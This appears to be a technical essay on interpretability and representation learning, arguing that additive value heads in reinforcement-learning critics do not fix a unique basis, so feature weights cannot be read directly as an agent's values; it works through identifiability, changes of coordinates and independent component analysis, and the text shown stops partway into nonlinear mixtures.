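# Can an agent's values be read from its latent coordinates? Disentanglement, identifiability and the choice of basis

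## What would it mean to read an agent's values from its latent coordinates?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the program so that it collects more reward over time. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. Many agents also contain a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its present situation onward. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, give the usual definition:

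$$v^{\pi}(s) = \text{average of } \left(r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right)$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, and $r_1, r_2, r_3$ and so on are the rewards at the steps that follow. The average covers everything that might happen from $s$ onward while the agent follows the policy $\pi$. The discount $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 10 a hundred steps away adds about 3.7.

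In practice nobody knows this function exactly, so a neural network, called the critic, learns to approximate it. $V$ stands for the critic's estimate. Value in this sense is a forecast of future reward, so a good critic assigns a high value to an empty corridor that leads to a treasure room, even though the corridor itself gives no reward. A high value for corridors therefore doesn't by itself mean that the agent cares about corridors (in whatever sense an agent cares about anything).

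### From an observation to a sum

A critic usually works in two stages. An encoder takes the observation $x$, for instance the picture on a game screen, and computes from it a list of internal activations $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$, which is the representation. Then a value head turns $z$ into a single number. The head is often very simple. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical case, an agent that picks a numerical method for a chemistry simulation. Its encoder has two layers of 128 neurons each, and its value head multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the same kind of head for language models, with a constant added. Written out, it is

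$$V = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_n z_n + b.$$

There is one term for each activation, and anyone who looks at this formula will be tempted to read it as a price list.

The list of numbers, however, depends on the choice of basis. The representation is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, and a basis is a set of directions along which one measures where the point lies. For example, a café three blocks east and one block north of the station has the coordinates (3, 1) when measured along those directions, but roughly (2.8, 1.4) when measured along the north-east and south-east diagonals. In a neural network, the obvious basis has one direction per neuron, but others are possible.

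The numbers that describe a point of the representation are its latent coordinates. The same phrase has a second use, in work on where data come from. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the common assumption that nature first draws a few hidden factors, such as which objects are in a scene and where they are, and then produces the image from them. Those hidden factors are latent coordinates too. A disentangled representation is one in which the two kinds line up, so that a change in one underlying factor changes one coordinate of the representation. (Locatello and colleagues note that the field has no single accepted formal definition, but this is the intuition behind most of the attempts.)

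A linear value head is a special case of the additive form:

$$V(z) = u_1(z_1) + u_2(z_2) + \dots + u_n(z_n) + c$$

Each $u_i$ is a function of one coordinate only. It may be a straight line, as in the linear head, or any curve. Adding 5 to $u_1$ and subtracting 5 from $c$ leaves $V$ unchanged, so each $u_i$ is fixed only up to a constant. An additive $V$ has no interactions between coordinates, so moving $z_1$ from one setting to another changes $V$ by the same amount whatever the other coordinates are.

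Many sensible value functions fail that condition. In Crafter, the simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft that Naderi and colleagues use, an agent can collect a diamond only if it already carries an iron pickaxe. A good forecast should rise a great deal when a diamond comes into view of an agent with the pickaxe, and much less for an agent without one. No sum of a diamond term and a pickaxe term can behave like that. Water is another example. Naderi and colleagues define its advantage as the critic's value with water in view minus its value without, at given levels of health and internal water supply. If $V$ were additive in water in view, health and internal supply, this difference would be the same for a parched agent and one that has just drunk.

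### The coin and the wall

Take an agent that runs from left to right through the levels of a video game. At the far right end of every training level lies a coin, right next to a wall. Reaching the coin pays 10, and nothing else pays anything. (This is a stripped-down version of CoinRun, the game that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.) Suppose the encoder boils each picture down to two numbers. The first, $z_1$, runs from 0 when there is no coin in view to 1 when the coin is in plain view, and $z_2$ does the same for the end wall. Suppose also that the trained critic computes

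$$V(z) = 5 + 3z_1 + 2z_2.$$

In this invented example, the estimate is 5 with neither object in view, 8 with only the coin, 7 with only the wall, and 10 with both. The function is additive because the coin adds 3 whether or not the wall is there.

The tempting reading is that this agent values coins at 3 and walls at 2.

### A sum of terms is not yet a list of values

That reading combines two claims. The first is that $V$ is additive in $z_1$ and $z_2$. This is about the shape of a function, and we can check it with arithmetic. The second is that the two terms represent two separate things the agent values. This is about the agent, and it requires three more things to be true. Each coordinate has to track one thing in the world. The division into these terms has to belong to the agent rather than to the person who wrote the formula. And what each coordinate tracks has to matter to the agent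 in its own right, rather than only as a sign of something else.

A formula can have several terms even when it tracks only one quantity. Someone who estimates a room's temperature by averaging two thermometers uses an additive formula with two terms, but the room has only one temperature, and the second term is there because the second reading is also evidence about it. The wall in the game may have its own term for the same reason, since it gives no reward but appears where the coin appears. Separate values also need not combine additively. A person may care about good food and about company as two separate things and still enjoy the food more when friends are at the table, so that person's satisfaction is not a sum of a food term and a company term.

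People want the stronger claim because it would help them distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the difference with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If Alice likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she only wants to be healthy and would rather have had the ice cream, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases. Behaviour leaves a similar doubt about artificial agents, which is a reason to look inside them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) searches the internal activations of language-model agents for representations of their surroundings and plans during a navigation task.

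*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that probing an agent for goals requires assuming that goals form a list and that someone can specify the items on it. For example, winning a tennis match, winning it by a certain margin and winning it within a certain time are different goals, and the prober must decide beforehand which of them to test for. An additive value function seems to avoid this problem because its terms supply the list. That is a large part of its appeal, and it is also why it matters whether a different choice of coordinates would have produced a different list.

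### Unique up to what?

The property at stake is called identifiability. Something is identifiable if the stated evidence determines it uniquely. Taken literally, this standard is nearly always too strict. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) gives a standard example from independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent hidden sources from a mixture of them, such as separate voices from a recording of several people talking. No method can determine which source is number one, because the recording doesn't contain the numbering. Researchers therefore require uniqueness only up to a specified set of allowed changes, such as renumbering the sources.

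*Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) has a compact general definition. Let $g^{-1}$ be the true map from observations back to the hidden factors, and let $\tilde g^{-1}$ be the map that a network has learned. The network identifies the factors up to a set $\mathcal{A}$ of invertible maps if

$$\tilde g^{-1} = a \circ g^{-1} \quad \text{for some } a \in \mathcal{A}.$$

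This means that the learned coordinates are the true ones after some transformation from the allowed set $\mathcal{A}$. The larger $\mathcal{A}$ is, the less we learn about the true coordinates, and if it contains every invertible map, we learn almost nothing. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) warns that a result of this form is useful only when the set is narrow enough to support a meaningful conclusion.

Four sets come up often. The list below orders them by how much they interfere with a coordinate-by-coordinate reading. The coin and wall coordinates $(z_1, z_2)$ are assumed to be the true ones.

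1. Reordering and rescaling. The network might deliver $(-4z_2,\ 10z_1)$. There is still one number for the coin and one for the wall, and only their order, units and signs have changed. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, point out that nobody could resolve even the signs in a principled way: should an object's horizontal position count up from left to right, or from right to left? *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* treats the case where only the order is open as the gold standard.

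2. A separate distortion of each coordinate, with reordering also allowed. Now the network might deliver $(e^{z_1},\ z_2 + z_2^3)$. Equal steps in the coin's visibility no longer give equal steps in the number, so sizes and differences lose their meaning. But the first number still depends on the coin and nothing else. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) takes recovery up to this set as its definition of disentanglement.

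3. Any invertible linear map, for instance $(z_1 + z_2,\ z_1 - z_2)$. Each number now depends on both the coin and the wall. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) makes the point that a linear map can mix up the variables in just this way, so that one true factor is spread over several learned coordinates. Rotations belong here. They preserve all distances between points, and Nelson and colleagues treat them, together with reflections and shifts, as a smaller set of their own.

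4. Any smooth invertible map whose inverse is also smooth, which mathematicians call a diffeomorphism. An example is $(z_1 + z_2^2,\ z_2)$, and far more contorted ones qualify. Situations that differed before still differ, and nearby situations stay near each other, but no single coordinate need stand for anything. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) calls identifiability up to such maps relatively weak and treats it as a first step.

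Neither the set of separate distortions nor the set of linear maps contains the other, because separate distortions can bend the axes but not mix them, and linear maps can mix them but not bend them. Linear maps come later in the list because, once the axes are mixed, we can no longer say "this number is about the coin". Smooth invertible maps can do both, and they include all the others.

### Two questions about uniqueness

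Identifiability is always relative to some evidence, and two quite different bodies of evidence are in play here.

The first question is how far the training data determine the representation a network learns. If someone retrains the coin agent on the same levels from a different random start, will the new representation match the old one, up to an allowed change? Nelson and colleagues consider any two parameter settings that minimise the training loss, with representation functions $f$ and $f'$. They call the representation statistically near-identifiable if there is always an allowed change $h$ that brings $h \circ f'$ to within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $f$. They distinguish this from structural identifiability, which requires the representation to match the hidden factors that produced the data. A hundred training runs could all produce the same representation without it matching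 those factors.

In the coin example, the coin and the wall always appear together in training, so the critic is trained only on the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), except when the coin or the wall is partly out of view. The function $5 + 3z_1 + 2z_2$ gives 5 and 10 at these points. So do $5 + 5z_1$, which gives the wall no weight, $5 + 5z_2$, which gives the coin no weight, and $5 + 8z_1 - 3z_2$, which gives the wall a negative weight. If training reliably produces one of these functions rather than the others, something other than the fit to those two points must be responsible.

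The other question is what a given trained network fixes about its own description. Once training is over, the critic computes $5 + 3z_1 + 2z_2$, every weight is open to inspection, and one can feed in any picture, including a coin with no wall. We can therefore tell how much the estimate rises when a coin appears, but not whether "a coin term and a wall term" is the one right way to divide the function up. Someone else may prefer to describe the same points by $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$, and it is not obvious what in the network would prove that person wrong. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this kind of uniqueness the identifiability of explanation, meaning that under fixed standards for validity, exactly one explanation of the network's behaviour passes. In their account, two explanations conflict when both aim to explain the same behaviour,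 with the same way of simplifying it, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Whether training always produces the same critic and whether a given critic has a single correct description are separate questions. Training might produce a different critic every time, say one with weights 3 and 2 and the next with weights 1 and 4, even though each has a single correct description. It might also produce the same critic every time, up to a rotation of its representation, with nothing inside that critic to single out one set of axes.

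## Does a value function stay additive when the coordinates change?

The coin agent's critic computes $V = 5 + 3z_1 + 2z_2$, where $z_1$ is the coin's visibility and $z_2$ the wall's. In the coordinates $s = z_1 + z_2$ and $d = z_1 - z_2$, the same critic computes

$$V = 5 + 2.5s + 0.5d.$$

A picture with only the coin has $s = 1$ and $d = 1$, which gives 8 as before. A picture with only the wall has $s = 1$ and $d = -1$, which gives 7. The new formula is also additive, but its weights are 2.5 for the total and 0.5 for the difference, instead of 3 for the coin and 2 for the wall.

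### Linear heads are additive in every basis

The same thing happens with any linear head and any linear change of coordinates. Write the head as $V = w \cdot z$, leaving out the constant, and let $A$ be any invertible matrix. Then

$$V = w \cdot z = (A^{-\top} w) \cdot (Az),$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $A$, transposed. The change multiplies the activations by $A$ and the weights by $A^{-\top}$, and the two cancel. The right-hand side is again a weighted sum of coordinates, so a linear head is additive in every linear basis.

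The weights, on the other hand, can change as much as we like. Take the simple case $V = \text{coin} + \text{wall}$, in which both weights are 1. Keep $a = \text{coin}$ and replace the wall by $b = \text{coin} + \text{wall}$. Now $V = b$, and the coin's weight has fallen from 1 to 0 although we left the coin coordinate alone. For the critic with weights 3 and 2, use $a = z_1$ and $b = z_2 + kz_1$, with any number $k$:

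$$V = 5 + (3 - 2k)\,a + 2b.$$

The coin's weight is 1 for $k = 1$, 0 for $k = 1.5$ and $-1$ for $k = 2$, so coins look good, irrelevant or bad depending on the other coordinate we chose. In general, a suitable $A$ turns any list of weights other than all zeros into any other such list. Rotations are a little more restrictive because they keep the sum of the squared weights at $3^2 + 2^2 = 13$, but they still allow all the weight to be on one coordinate, $(\sqrt{13}, 0)$, or split equally between the two, $(\sqrt{6.5}, \sqrt{6.5})$.

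Which of a head's weights are zero depends on the choice of coordinates, just as the sizes of the weights do. If a head reads a hundred activations and gives all but five of them a weight of zero, it doesn't follow that the agent cares about five things. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, prove that if a linear function gives zero weight to some coordinates but not all of them, then after almost any invertible linear change of coordinates it has no zero weights. Their subject is medical statistics, where a researcher may want to use a network's features of a scan to correct for differences between patients. They also found that a linear classifier using such features lost its zero weights as they applied more and more random rotations.

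### Why the coin's weight changes when the coin coordinate doesn't

A weight in a linear head is a partial derivative, the rate at which $V$ changes as one coordinate rises and the others stay fixed. In the original coordinates, the coin's weight is measured with the wall held fixed. With $a = \text{coin}$ and $b = \text{coin} + \text{wall}$, it is measured with the total held fixed, so a coin can come into view only if the wall goes out of view. For the critic with weights 3 and 2, this changes the coin's weight from 3 to 1. Both weights are correct, because $V$ rises by $8 - 5 = 3$ when a coin appears and by $8 - 7 = 1$ when a coin replaces the wall.

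*The second fundamental confusion of calculus*, a forum post that takes its example from Roger Penrose's book *The Road to Reality*, has the general rule. If $X = x$ and $Y = y + x$, then

$$f_X = f_x - f_y, \qquad f_Y = f_y,$$

where a subscript marks the variable of differentiation. Most people would guess the opposite, because $X$ is the coordinate that kept its definition and yet it is the one whose derivative changes.

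Calculus Subwiki's *Meaning of partial derivative depends on entire coordinate system* gives the example of a country whose military spending depends only on its population and its GDP per head. How spending varies with GDP per head depends on whether population or total GDP is held fixed, and the two rates of change can even have opposite signs. If every country spent 2% of its total GDP on the military, spending would rise with GDP per head at a fixed population but would not change with it at a fixed total GDP.

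Physicists deal with this by writing the fixed variable as a subscript, a notation that Oregon State University's *Partial Derivatives* urges physics teachers to introduce with lots of pictures. In that notation,

$$\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial\,\text{coin}}\right)_{\text{wall}} = 3, \qquad \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial\,\text{coin}}\right)_{\text{coin}+\text{wall}} = 1.$$

A list of feature weights needs such subscripts as well, and "the weight of the coin feature" is incomplete without them.

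If the weights are read as a "direction of value", that direction also depends on the coordinates. In the original coordinates, the weights $(3, 2)$ give a direction of three parts coin to two parts wall. With $a = \text{coin}$ and $b = \text{coin} + \text{wall}$, the weights are $(1, 2)$, and a step of 1 in $a$ and 2 in $b$ increases coin and wall equally. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that no rule for turning weights into directions gives the same direction under every linear change of coordinates, except the useless rule that sends everything to zero. Getting a direction from the weights requires first choosing how to measure distance in the representation space.

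Their criterion for when this dependence matters is useful. If someone can rewrite a network's parameters so that the network still computes the same function but some quantity read from its activations changes, that quantity belongs to the parameterisation and not to the model. With a linear head, new head weights can always compensate for an invertible linear change in the representation. Whether the encoder can produce that change depends on how its last layer works.

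### Curved heads and the mixed-derivative test

A head with curved terms is a different matter, because then additivity may fail. To see how, take any four situations at the corners of a rectangle in coordinate space and compute

$$V(z_1', z_2') - V(z_1', z_2) - V(z_1, z_2') + V(z_1, z_2).$$

If $V$ is additive, every term cancels and the result is zero. For the coin and the wall, it is $10 - 8 - 7 + 5 = 0$. For the Crafter agent that needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, suppose the critic's estimates, which are invented here, are 2 with neither the pickaxe nor a diamond in view, 3 with only the pickaxe, 2.5 with only a diamond in view and 9 with both. The result is $9 - 3 - 2.5 + 2 = 5.5$, so $V$ is not additive in diamond and pickaxe.

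For smooth functions, shrinking the rectangle to a point turns this test into a condition on the mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 V / \partial z_1 \partial z_2$. *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (2023) gives the standard result that a function splits into a sum exactly when this derivative is zero everywhere. If the mixed derivative is zero on a whole box, $\partial V/\partial z_1$ doesn't change with $z_2$, so it is a function of $z_1$ alone. Integrating it over $z_1$ gives a function of $z_1$ plus a term that can depend only on $z_2$.

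With more than two coordinates, $V$ is additive only if the mixed derivative of every pair is zero everywhere. Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024) prove a more detailed version in *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*, where each pair whose mixed derivative is zero everywhere rules out all terms that contain both of its coordinates. The Hessian matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives, with the mixed ones off the diagonal, so $V$ is additive if and only if $H$ is diagonal at every point. If the old coordinates are $z = By$, where $y$ are the new ones and $B$ is an invertible matrix, the Hessian in the new coordinates is $B^\top H B$, which need not be diagonal even if $H$ is.

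Whether a value function stays additive under a rotation of the axes depends on the function. A 45-degree rotation, for example, gives the new coordinates $a = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (z_2 - z_1)/\sqrt2$.

The product $z_1 z_2$ gains additivity:

$$z_1 z_2 = \tfrac14\left[(z_1+z_2)^2 - (z_1-z_2)^2\right] = \tfrac12\left(a^2 - b^2\right).$$

Friedman and Stuetzle (1981), in *Projection Pursuit Methods for Data Analysis*, used this identity to illustrate a method that searches data for informative directions. For values, it implies that whether two things interact depends on the coordinates, as the weights do. Let $z_1$ be 1 when a diamond is in view and $z_2$ be 1 when the agent carries a pickaxe, so that $z_1 z_2$ is 1 only when both hold. That product is a sum of a term for $z_1 + z_2$ and a term for $z_1 - z_2$, but not of a diamond term and a pickaxe term. (With both present it gives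 $\tfrac14 \cdot 4 - 0 = 1$, and with the diamond alone $\tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = 0$.) *On Separation of Variables* uses the same identity to show that a change of coordinates can make a function lose separability. It defines a function as separable if it is a product of one-variable functions, so $xy$ is no longer separable when the new coordinates turn it into a difference of squares.

The sum $z_1^2 + z_2^2$ stays additive under every rotation because it is the squared distance from the origin. At the point (3, 4), the terms are 9 and 16, which total 25. After the 45-degree turn, they are 24.5 and 0.5, and the total is still 25. *The Hidden Convexity of Spectral Clustering* (2014), which looks for hidden bases in functions of this general kind, gives this function as a case with no uniquely defined basis.

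With cubes, the same rotation destroys additivity:

$$z_1^3 + z_2^3 = \frac{a^3 + 3ab^2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The mixed derivative in the new coordinates is $3\sqrt2\,b$, which is zero only on the line $b = 0$.

A function may also look entangled only because we are using the wrong axes. Ba and colleagues plot a sum of two sine waves that run along the diagonals. It isn't a sum of one-variable functions in the original coordinates, but it is after a 45-degree rotation. They also give a procedure for finding such a rotation from the function's gradients and Hessians at many points. The procedure first drops the directions along which the function never changes. It then looks for one rotation that makes all the Hessians as close to block-diagonal as possible, and finally searches for further rotations that remove as many of the remaining off-diagonal entries as possible. Someone could apply this procedure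 to a trained critic's head to see whether any rotation makes it additive.

For most curved functions, the answer would be no. *Generic identifiability of pairs of ternary forms* (2021) recalls the classical fact that, if we allow complex numbers, a typical pair of quadratic forms is diagonal in exactly one common basis, apart from order and scale. The Hessian at each point is a quadratic form, so the Hessians at two points usually determine the axes. The Hessian at a third point need not be diagonal in those axes unless the function has a special shape.

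### Which changes of basis keep a curved sum additive?

Schulte and colleagues prove that if at least one term of an additive function is curved, almost every invertible linear map destroys the additivity. Reordering and rescaling the coordinates preserve it without mixing them, but rotations also preserve the additivity of $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, and they do mix the coordinates. To read values from the terms, we therefore need to know exactly which maps preserve additivity. The derivation below is not taken from a paper, but it uses little more than the chain rule.

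Let $V = \sum_k u_k(z_k)$ on an open box, so that each $z_k$ can move freely within an interval of its own, and let every $u_k$ have a second derivative. Let $z = By$ with $B$ invertible, so that $z_k = \sum_i B_{ki}\, y_i$. Differentiating with respect to two different new coordinates gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial y_i\, \partial y_j} = \sum_k B_{ki} B_{kj}\, u_k''(z_k).$$

For $V$ to be additive in $y$, this sum must be zero at every point for all $i \neq j$.

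If a single old coordinate $z_k$ changes and the others stay fixed, only the term $B_{ki}B_{kj}\,u_k''(z_k)$ in the sum can change. The sum must stay at zero, so this term must be constant. If $u_k''$ is not constant, then $B_{ki}B_{kj} = 0$. Since this holds for every pair $i \neq j$, row $k$ of $B$ has at most one nonzero entry. A row of an invertible matrix can't be all zeros, so it has exactly one, and $z_k$ is a rescaled copy of a single new coordinate.

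If no $u_k''$ is constant, all the rows have this form. No two rows can have their nonzero entry in the same column, because $B$ would then not be invertible. So $B$ only reorders and rescales the coordinates, and the set of axes is unique.

A constant $u_k''$ means that $u_k$ is either quadratic or linear. Quadratic terms can mix with one another if there are at least two of them, and giving them different sizes doesn't prevent this. The function $z_1^2 + 4z_2^2$ is no longer additive after a 45-degree turn, but with $a = (z_1 + 2z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (z_1 - 2z_2)/\sqrt2$ it equals $a^2 + b^2$. Different sizes therefore protect the axes only against pure rotations. A single quadratic term among terms of other kinds keeps its axis, because it has nothing to mix with. (Quadratic terms have much the same role here as Gaussian sources in independent component analysis.)

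Linear terms are worse still. Their second derivative is zero, so they drop out of the sum and the condition places no restriction on their rows of $B$. Take $V = z_1^3 + z_2$ and change to $y_1 = z_1$ and $y_2 = z_1 + z_2$. Then

$$V = y_1^3 - y_1 + y_2,$$

which is still additive. The cubic term has kept its coordinate, as it must, but it has changed from a function that never falls into one that falls between about $-0.58$ and $0.58$. Even where curvature fixes an axis, then, a linear term elsewhere in the sum can change the slope along it.

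With a linear head, $V$ is additive in every basis of the latent space, so additivity can't identify a particular one. This is the worst case, and linear heads are among the most common designs. A strongly nonlinear encoder doesn't help, because it only determines which $z$ the head receives, and $V$ is still linear in $z$. One could instead use the previous layer, where $V$ is a nonlinear function of the activations, but there may be no basis in which it is additive there.

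Many networks are built from piecewise linear functions, which have no second derivative at their kinks. The four-corner test replaces the derivative there and leads to the same conclusion. For example, $|z_1| + |z_2|$ becomes $\sqrt2 \max(|a|, |b|)$ after the 45-degree turn. At the corners of the square where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, the test gives $\sqrt2 - \sqrt2 - \sqrt2 + 0 = -\sqrt2$, so the function is not additive in $a$ and $b$. A kink fixes an axis just as a curve does, as long as the box contains the kink. In a region without kinks, the function is linear and stays additive under any linear change of coordinates.

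### Finding the axes

Some methods can find the axes when they are unique. Belkin, Rademacher and Voss (2014), in *Eigenvectors of Orthogonally Decomposable Functions*, study sums of one-variable functions along hidden perpendicular axes. Their method needs only the function's gradient. It starts at a random point at distance 1 from the origin, computes the gradient there, rescales it to length 1, takes the result as the new point, and repeats. They prove that, under conditions on the curvature of the terms, this converges to a hidden axis (up to sign) with probability 1.

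For $z_1^4 + z_2^4$, the method moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.92, 0.39), then to (0.997, 0.075), and then to a point within 0.001 of the first axis. For $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the gradient at every point is twice the point, so the method stays where it started. Belkin and colleagues treat quadratic functions as a limiting case that their conditions exclude. For quadratic functions, the older theory of eigenvectors gives a set of perpendicular axes, which is unique only if no two quadratic terms have the same coefficient.

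Economists have a uniqueness theorem of their own, and at first sight it seems to settle the matter more generally. It concerns a person who ranks bundles of goods. Call the ranking coordinate-independent if the comparison of two bundles never depends on goods of which both contain the same amount. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) states a result of a kind that goes back to Gérard Debreu in 1959: if such a ranking is continuous and at least three goods matter to it, then an additive utility function represents it. The terms of that function are unique up to one common change of scale and the addition of constants. (With only two goods, the ranking has to satisfy a further condition.)

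This result is strong because it derives the terms from the ranking alone, whether they are linear or curved. But the theorem takes the list of goods as given. Bread and wine are separate items regardless of anyone's preferences, whereas the coordinates of a learned representation aren't guaranteed to be separate in this way. If the list were "bread plus wine" and "bread minus wine", and the ranking met the theorem's conditions for that list, the theorem would give the terms for those quantities instead.

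### Curved coordinates

So far the new coordinates have been linear combinations of the old ones. If they can also be nonlinear functions of the old ones, the uniqueness result fails even for cubes. For example, if $y_1 = z_1^3$ and $y_2 = z_2^3$, then $z_1^3 + z_2^3$ becomes the linear head $y_1 + y_2$, and as we saw, linear changes can redistribute its weights arbitrarily. The curvature is therefore evidence for a particular set of axes only if the scale along each axis is meaningful.

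One might expect that a linear head at least forces any rival description with a linear head to be a linear change of the original. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, examined this hope in a setting where a model has to predict a target from hidden causes, and showed that it fails. The coin critic makes an easy illustration. Let

$$y_1 = z_1 - 2z_2^3, \qquad y_2 = z_2 + 3z_2^3.$$

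This change is invertible because $y_2$ increases with $z_2$, so we can recover $z_2$ from $y_2$ and then find $z_1$. Substituting gives $5 + 3y_1 + 2y_2 = 5 + 3z_1 + 2z_2$. The formula keeps its form and its weights, 3 and 2, but $y_1$ is no longer the coin's visibility. A picture with only the wall has $y_1 = -2$ and $y_2 = 4$, so its value is $5 - 6 + 8 = 7$, the same as in the original coordinates.

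A linear head restricts only one combination of the coordinates, the one that equals $V$. Bing and colleagues prove that the remaining $n - 1$ dimensions can change in any invertible way. They also show that predicting the target well, even across interventions on all the hidden causes, determines only the encoder and the head taken together. Applying any invertible map at the end of the encoder and undoing it at the start of the head leaves every prediction unchanged.

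We can go one step further and make $V$ itself a coordinate. Take a point where $V$ changes in at least one direction, which means that its gradient is not zero. Suppose it changes with $z_1$. Near that point, let $y_1 = V(z)$ and keep $z_2, \dots, z_n$ as they are. By the inverse function theorem, a standard result of calculus, these are valid coordinates in a small enough neighbourhood, and in them

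$$V = y_1.$$

If we take the value function itself as a coordinate, $y_1 = V$, it has only one term. For the product $V = z_1 z_2$, we can keep $z_2$ as the other coordinate wherever it is not zero, since $z_1 = y_1/z_2$. $V$ need not be additive to start with, so every smooth value function is additive in some coordinates near any point where its gradient is not zero. The "single thing the agent values" would then be its own forecast of reward, which is true but uninformative.

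At a typical point where the gradient vanishes, such as a peak, Morse's lemma provides local coordinates in which $V$ is a constant plus or minus some squares, which is also additive. So if all smooth coordinates are equally good, almost every smooth function counts as additive, at least locally, and we can learn nothing about the agent from the terms.

### What every choice of coordinates leaves alone

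Changing the coordinates of the representation doesn't change the critic's estimate for any situation, so the ranking of the situations and the differences between their values also stay the same.

Some facts about interactions also stay true when the coordinates change, if we state them in terms of situations. The equation $10 - 8 - 7 + 5 = 0$ concerns four pictures, and it holds whatever numbers the network uses to represent them. The pictures form a rectangle because a person chose to vary whether each one has a coin and whether it has a wall. Someone who picked four other pictures might find an interaction, and the two results would not conflict.

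Other facts hold under only some changes of coordinates. A linear change cannot alter whether $V$ is linear or whether some basis makes it additive, but a nonlinear change can. Schulte and colleagues add that linear changes also preserve a function's smoothness and the number of dimensions the data actually occupy. They recommend that statisticians working with a network's features rely on these two properties instead of additivity or sparsity.

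The differences in value that stay the same under every change of coordinates are always differences between whole situations. Dividing such a difference among features requires a further rule, which attribution methods supply.

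## Can data alone reveal the right latent coordinates?

A linear value head is additive in every basis, so we can't use it to choose the coordinates, but perhaps we can use the data. If an algorithm could work out the hidden factors behind pictures of a game level from the pictures alone, the terms of the value function would refer to something outside the network, and nobody would have to pick a basis by hand.

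### Linear mixtures

The most favourable case is a mixture that is just a weighted sum. With two voices and two microphones, the recordings are

$$x_1 = a_{11}s_1 + a_{12}s_2, \qquad x_2 = a_{21}s_1 + a_{22}s_2,$$

or $x = As$ for short. We know the recordings $x$ but neither the sources $s$ nor the matrix $A$. Independent component analysis, or ICA, looks for a linear transformation of $x$ whose outputs depend on one another as little as possible, which is how Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined it.

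Independence is a stronger requirement than zero correlation. Suppose each source is uniformly distributed between $-1$ and $1$, so the points $(s_1, s_2)$ fill a square. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same points fill a diamond. The new coordinates $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated but not independent, because when $a$ reaches its largest value, $\sqrt2$, $b$ must be 0. An algorithm that tests for independence can therefore reject these axes and keep rotating them until the points fill a square again.

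This doesn't work if both sources are Gaussian, meaning they follow the bell curve. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal spread have a density proportional to $e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. The points therefore form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation.

By Comon's theorem, this is the only obstacle. If at most one source is Gaussian, any linear transformation of $x$ that makes the outputs independent recovers the sources, up to their order and scale.

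A density with independent coordinates is a product of one-variable densities, so its logarithm is a sum. Theis (2004) proves Comon's result in *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* by applying the Hessian test for additivity to this logarithm. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) give a similar proof in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* and point out that only Gaussian densities have a quadratic logarithm. Gaussian sources can therefore mix with one another, just as the quadratic terms of a value function can.

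The logarithm of a density can't be linear along the whole number line, because the total probability would be infinite. This excludes the linear terms that were the worst case for value functions, so the data can determine axes that a linear value head leaves undetermined.

Suppose, for example, that the visibility of the coin and the visibility of the wall were independent and not Gaussian, and that the encoder delivered some linear mixture of the two. ICA on the encoder's outputs would recover them, and the head would then have one coin weight and one wall weight. The size of each weight would still depend on a convention. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the true variance of a source is unidentifiable, and that researchers usually set it to 1. If the coin's visibility has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the wall's has 0.4, this convention turns the weights 3 and 2 into 0.3 and 0.8,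 so the wall now has the larger one. (The signs are open as well.)

In the coin agent's training levels, the coin and the wall always appear together, so they are far from independent and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Nonlinear mixtures

An image depends nonlinearly on the positions of the objects in it. When a coin moves to the right, some pixels go dark and others light up, and no matrix can map the coin's position to the correct pixel values. The general problem is $x = f(s)$, where $f$ can be any smooth invertible function. In this setting, assuming that the latent coordinates are independent barely helps to identify them.

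Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed why in 1999, with a recipe that turns almost any data into independent coordinates. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, describe it in detail. Replace the first variable by its cumulative probability, then replace the second by its cumulative probability among the cases that share the same value of the first:

$$y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

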